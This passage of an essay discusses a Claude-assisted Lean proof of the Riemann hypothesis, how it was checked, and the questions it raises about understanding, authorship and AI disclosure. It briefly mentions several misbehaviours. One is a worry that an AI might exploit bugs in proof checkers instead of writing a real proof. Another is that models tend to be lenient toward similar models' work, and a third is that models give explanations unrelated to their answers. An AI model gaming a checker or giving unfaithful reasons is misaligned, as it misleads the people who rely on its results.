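His example concerns an older proof of a related hypothesis about function fields, where polynomials play much the same role as whole numbers. That proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to X needed a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians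 "fall out of their chairs".

On this account, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude found many of the main steps. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and benefits from its reputation, but he had a claim to one of the most famous discoveries in mathematics and gave much of the credit away.

The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog:

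1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, meaning that a computer can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
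4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, in different programming languages, accepted it.

The formal statement was written for Mathlib before the proof existed, in a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Neither Lean's own checker nor a second, independently written one found any errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. The next day it passed Rubinstein's checks, which included running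 six checkers.

Rubinstein ran the first of these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to write. Its job was to run programs that give the same result whoever runs them. Its role in writing the proof would have mattered a great deal if it had been giving its opinion, since models tend to be lenient towards work by similar models. Rubinstein also published the scripts, and other people got the same result.

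### What machine checking replaces

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone or something has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. No person could do this for Alpöge's original proof. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work, while the shorter version would take about five weeks. Even an author who made one mistake per million lines would have made about 17 in the original.

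Because a computer checked the proof, other mathematicians can believe the theorem even if they don't trust Alpöge or Claude. Otherwise they would have had to rely on Alpöge's care and honesty, as Hardwig thought scientists must do with one another. They still have to trust the checking programs, which can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

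People usually run a proof through several checkers, hoping that they do not share a bug. Breitner had also just created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

No proof checker can verify that the formal statement means what people intended. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the computer would accept a valid proof of the wrong thing.

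Lean code can also prove less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper reports a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

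The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and rests on definitions that experts have checked, but other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

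Machine checking also leaves people without an explanation. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright.

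In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share them. They think proof is special because it gives people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since a mathematician can in principle check it alone. Anyone with a large enough computer can also check the Riemann proof alone, but they learn only that the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this leaves out much of what mathematicians want. "Empty" seems too strong, though, because many theorems had been proved only by assuming some version of the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that assumption.

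The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and the award may depend on the missing explanation. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but announces no award. The institute says its rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

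### A test for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni offer a test for deciding which research tasks people can hand to AI, even an AI that is better at them. It has two parts:

- **Human understanding.** People may hand over a task only if researchers, as a community, can still make sense of the results, defend them and challenge them without the AI's help. They must also keep the skills this takes.
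- **Human direction.** People who are accountable for their decisions must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

They compare human direction to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and choosing.

They apply the test to research phases based on the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of roles that many publishers use to record who did what. The table shows three of these phases.

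| Task | What Heidari and Mohseni recommend | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization (choosing questions and hypotheses) | AI may propose them, but a named researcher must answer for the choice, give reasons for it and have real power to reject the AI's proposals | Alpöge chose the direction, by his own account |
| Investigation (carrying out the method) | It depends on where the understanding lies. AI can screen papers for a review, but replacing an ethnographer changes the research itself | Claude found many of the main steps, so much of the understanding lay in what Alpöge delegated |
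| Validation (checking the result) | AI can do a great deal, provided the researchers already understand the work | Computers checked a proof that people did not yet understand |

Heidari and Mohseni call a result like this *verified* but not yet *understood*. A result is verified if someone has checked it by a method the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose that researchers should state in a paper whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and should also state when they rely on an earlier result that nobody can explain. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and nobody could explain the proof, mathematicians would stop writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" and write instead that it is proved but not yet understood.

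Funders would pay people to work on understanding findings that have already been verified. They would start with findings that many others depend on, or whose failure would do serious harm. In mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis would be near the top of any such list.

Under a strict reading of the test, Alpöge should not have let Claude work beyond what he understood, since he could not know that anyone would be able to understand the result. But Heidari and Mohseni propose a label for verified findings, which they would not need if they wanted to forbid them, and they describe their recommendations as defaults that each field can adapt. The test seems more useful for deciding when research is finished than whether it may begin.

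It is also unclear how many people must understand a finding. Heidari and Mohseni want understanding to be spread across the community and passed on to new members, but they give no number. Rubinstein's thirteen unproved claims offer a rough way to track progress. Even a complete guide, though, would not show that anyone had understood it, especially if a model wrote most of the text.

### Two objections to the test

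Time and money spent explaining results that already work cannot be spent finding new ones. If AI could find a cure years sooner by itself, insisting on human-led research would mean more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test determines which findings count as understood, and that people can still use findings that fail it, such as a drug that has passed its trials. They add that using findings nobody understands is risky, because people cannot foresee or correct what might go wrong.

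In exceptional emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let AI carry out and interpret the research without human understanding. The people affected, or their representatives, would have to approve this democratically, and the researchers would have to disclose it. Explaining the results later would take priority. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some loss would remain. The objection is much more serious for medicine than for the Riemann hypothesis, because no patient is waiting for the proof and understanding is most of what mathematicians hoped to get from it.

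The other objection is that scientists have always depended on what other people understand, as Hardwig's physicists did, so depending on AI is nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a scientist relies on a human expert, somebody in the community understands the claim, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI's result, the community lacks such a person. They cite the philosopher Ortmann, who argues that an AI's established reliability is enough to justify relying on it. They reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding.

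In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. Alpöge had a strategy too, but Claude seems to have gone well beyond it. People can question Claude about its proof, as they can a human expert, so this gap in understanding may not last long. They would need to check its explanations, since a model can give reasons that played no part in its answer.

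### Rules about authorship and credit

Most journals do not accept an AI as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that papers should not list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. *Nature* adopted a similar rule that year. These rules protect readers by giving them a person to question, but they do less to record who deserves credit. If Alpöge alone signed a paper about the proof, readers would know who answers for it but not where many of the ideas came from.

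Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in 2025, took the opposite approach and asked for papers with an AI as first author. Listing the AI keeps an honest record of who did the work, but a reader who later finds a mistake still needs a human co-author who can correct or withdraw the paper.

A journal can protect both accountability and credit by listing as authors only people who answer for the work, and describing the AI's part in a separate statement. Two of the principles in *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) are that mathematicians must rethink authorship and recognition, and that the requirements for correctness stay the same whatever tool someone uses.

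Many mathematicians do not yet say whether they used AI. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined 152 new papers in two areas of mathematics.

| What the paper said about AI | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 (56%) |
| The authors used none | 6 (4%) |
| They used it only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 (5%) |
| They used it for the mathematics | 53 (35%) |

Of the 67 papers with a statement on AI use, 79% reported using AI for the mathematics. Authors who used AI are probably more likely to include a statement, so the share may be lower among the other 85 papers. But readers cannot assume that people did all the work in a paper without a statement. The publisher Springer plans to require a statement with every new submission by the end of 2026.

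The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* defends the traditional link between credit and responsibility. Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and colleagues published it in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration lists as a value of mathematics that results have specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. One of its recommendations, as De Toffoli and Duede quote it, is to "affirm the humanity of authorship".

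The declaration is also meant to protect the people whose published work models learn from, since models often fail to cite the work they draw on. Listing human authors does not solve this problem. Alpöge's note at least includes a timeline of the advances that led to the proof, starting with an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October.

Another of the declaration's values is that nobody should need private knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. Large formal proofs make this hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic, whose work he was meant to check independently, gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein avoided borrowing equipment for the Riemann proof by using his university's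 servers, and the shorter version should let more people run such checks.

Reviewers' time needs protection too, because AI makes papers easy to produce while human reviewers remain scarce. Heidari and Mohseni want journals and conferences to limit how many papers each author may submit. AI could openly check a paper's statistics, code and references, but a human reviewer whose name the editor knows would have to understand the main argument and answer for the verdict.

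They also want universities to judge researchers on a few works that each researcher chooses, and to give more credit for textbooks, reviews and teaching. Someone who spent a year understanding three results would then be protected against a rival who used AI to produce thirty. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who also wants less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on explaining it well.

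A short list of papers does not show that their author understands them. Heidari and Mohseni recommend oral defences and live analyses for doctoral students, since nobody can verify whether a student used AI. A student might memorise a model's explanation, like the chauffeur who delivered Planck's lecture, but would still have to answer questions about it.

### Making sure that somebody checks

When many people could check something, each may assume that somebody else has. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. For example, if hundreds of mathematicians know that a proof has passed Lean, each may assume that another has read the formal statement.

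Something like this may have happened with the papers that OpenAI released in October. In mid-November Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that for many of them nobody had yet systematically run the tests that show whether the Lean code proves what it should. Nothing prevented anyone from running them, but there were hundreds of papers to check, so a lack of time may explain the delay just as well.

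If people publicly record who has checked what, others can see such gaps. Bartosz Naskręcki keeps a record like this for the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein lists it alongside other people's checks. But a record does not make anyone fill a gap, so it also helps to assign each check to a named person.

Anthropic named the people involved when it described an earlier result that Claude found about the zeta function. Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined Claude's argument to understand it, and Eric Easley worked with Claude on a Lean version. Anyone who doubted the result would have known to ask Alpöge and Furman about the ideas and Easley about the code.

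Having a named person answer for the result is just as useful when an AI does the checking. A hospital could tell an agent to check every recommendation for dangerous doses, but patients would still need a pharmacist who answers for the recommendations.

### A statement of who checked what

De Bie recommends that authors who use AI for mathematics state which model they used, which parts of the work it contributed to and what it did in each, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. Heidari and Mohseni's disclosure is a good example. It says that Claude suggested the wording of their two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes, and drafted the disclosure from a record of their sessions. It also lists what each of them did without AI.

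A statement for the Riemann proof should also say who checked each part, and what nobody has finished checking. In early December 2026, it could have read:

> By Alpöge's account, Levent Alpöge chose the approach and Claude (exact version) found many of the main steps. Alpöge and Claude produced the original 17-million-line formal proof, and Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude produced the 76,000-line version. Contributors to Mathlib wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory checked that it matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, Andrew Sutherland and others ran independent computer checks on the original proof, and Rubinstein and Sutherland also checked the shorter version. They found no errors. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run his check of the original, and his scripts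 are public. The result is verified but not yet understood. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, is unfinished, and the draft of 22 November leaves thirteen claims unproved. Alpöge answers for the announcement and for this statement, and each person named above answers for their own checks.
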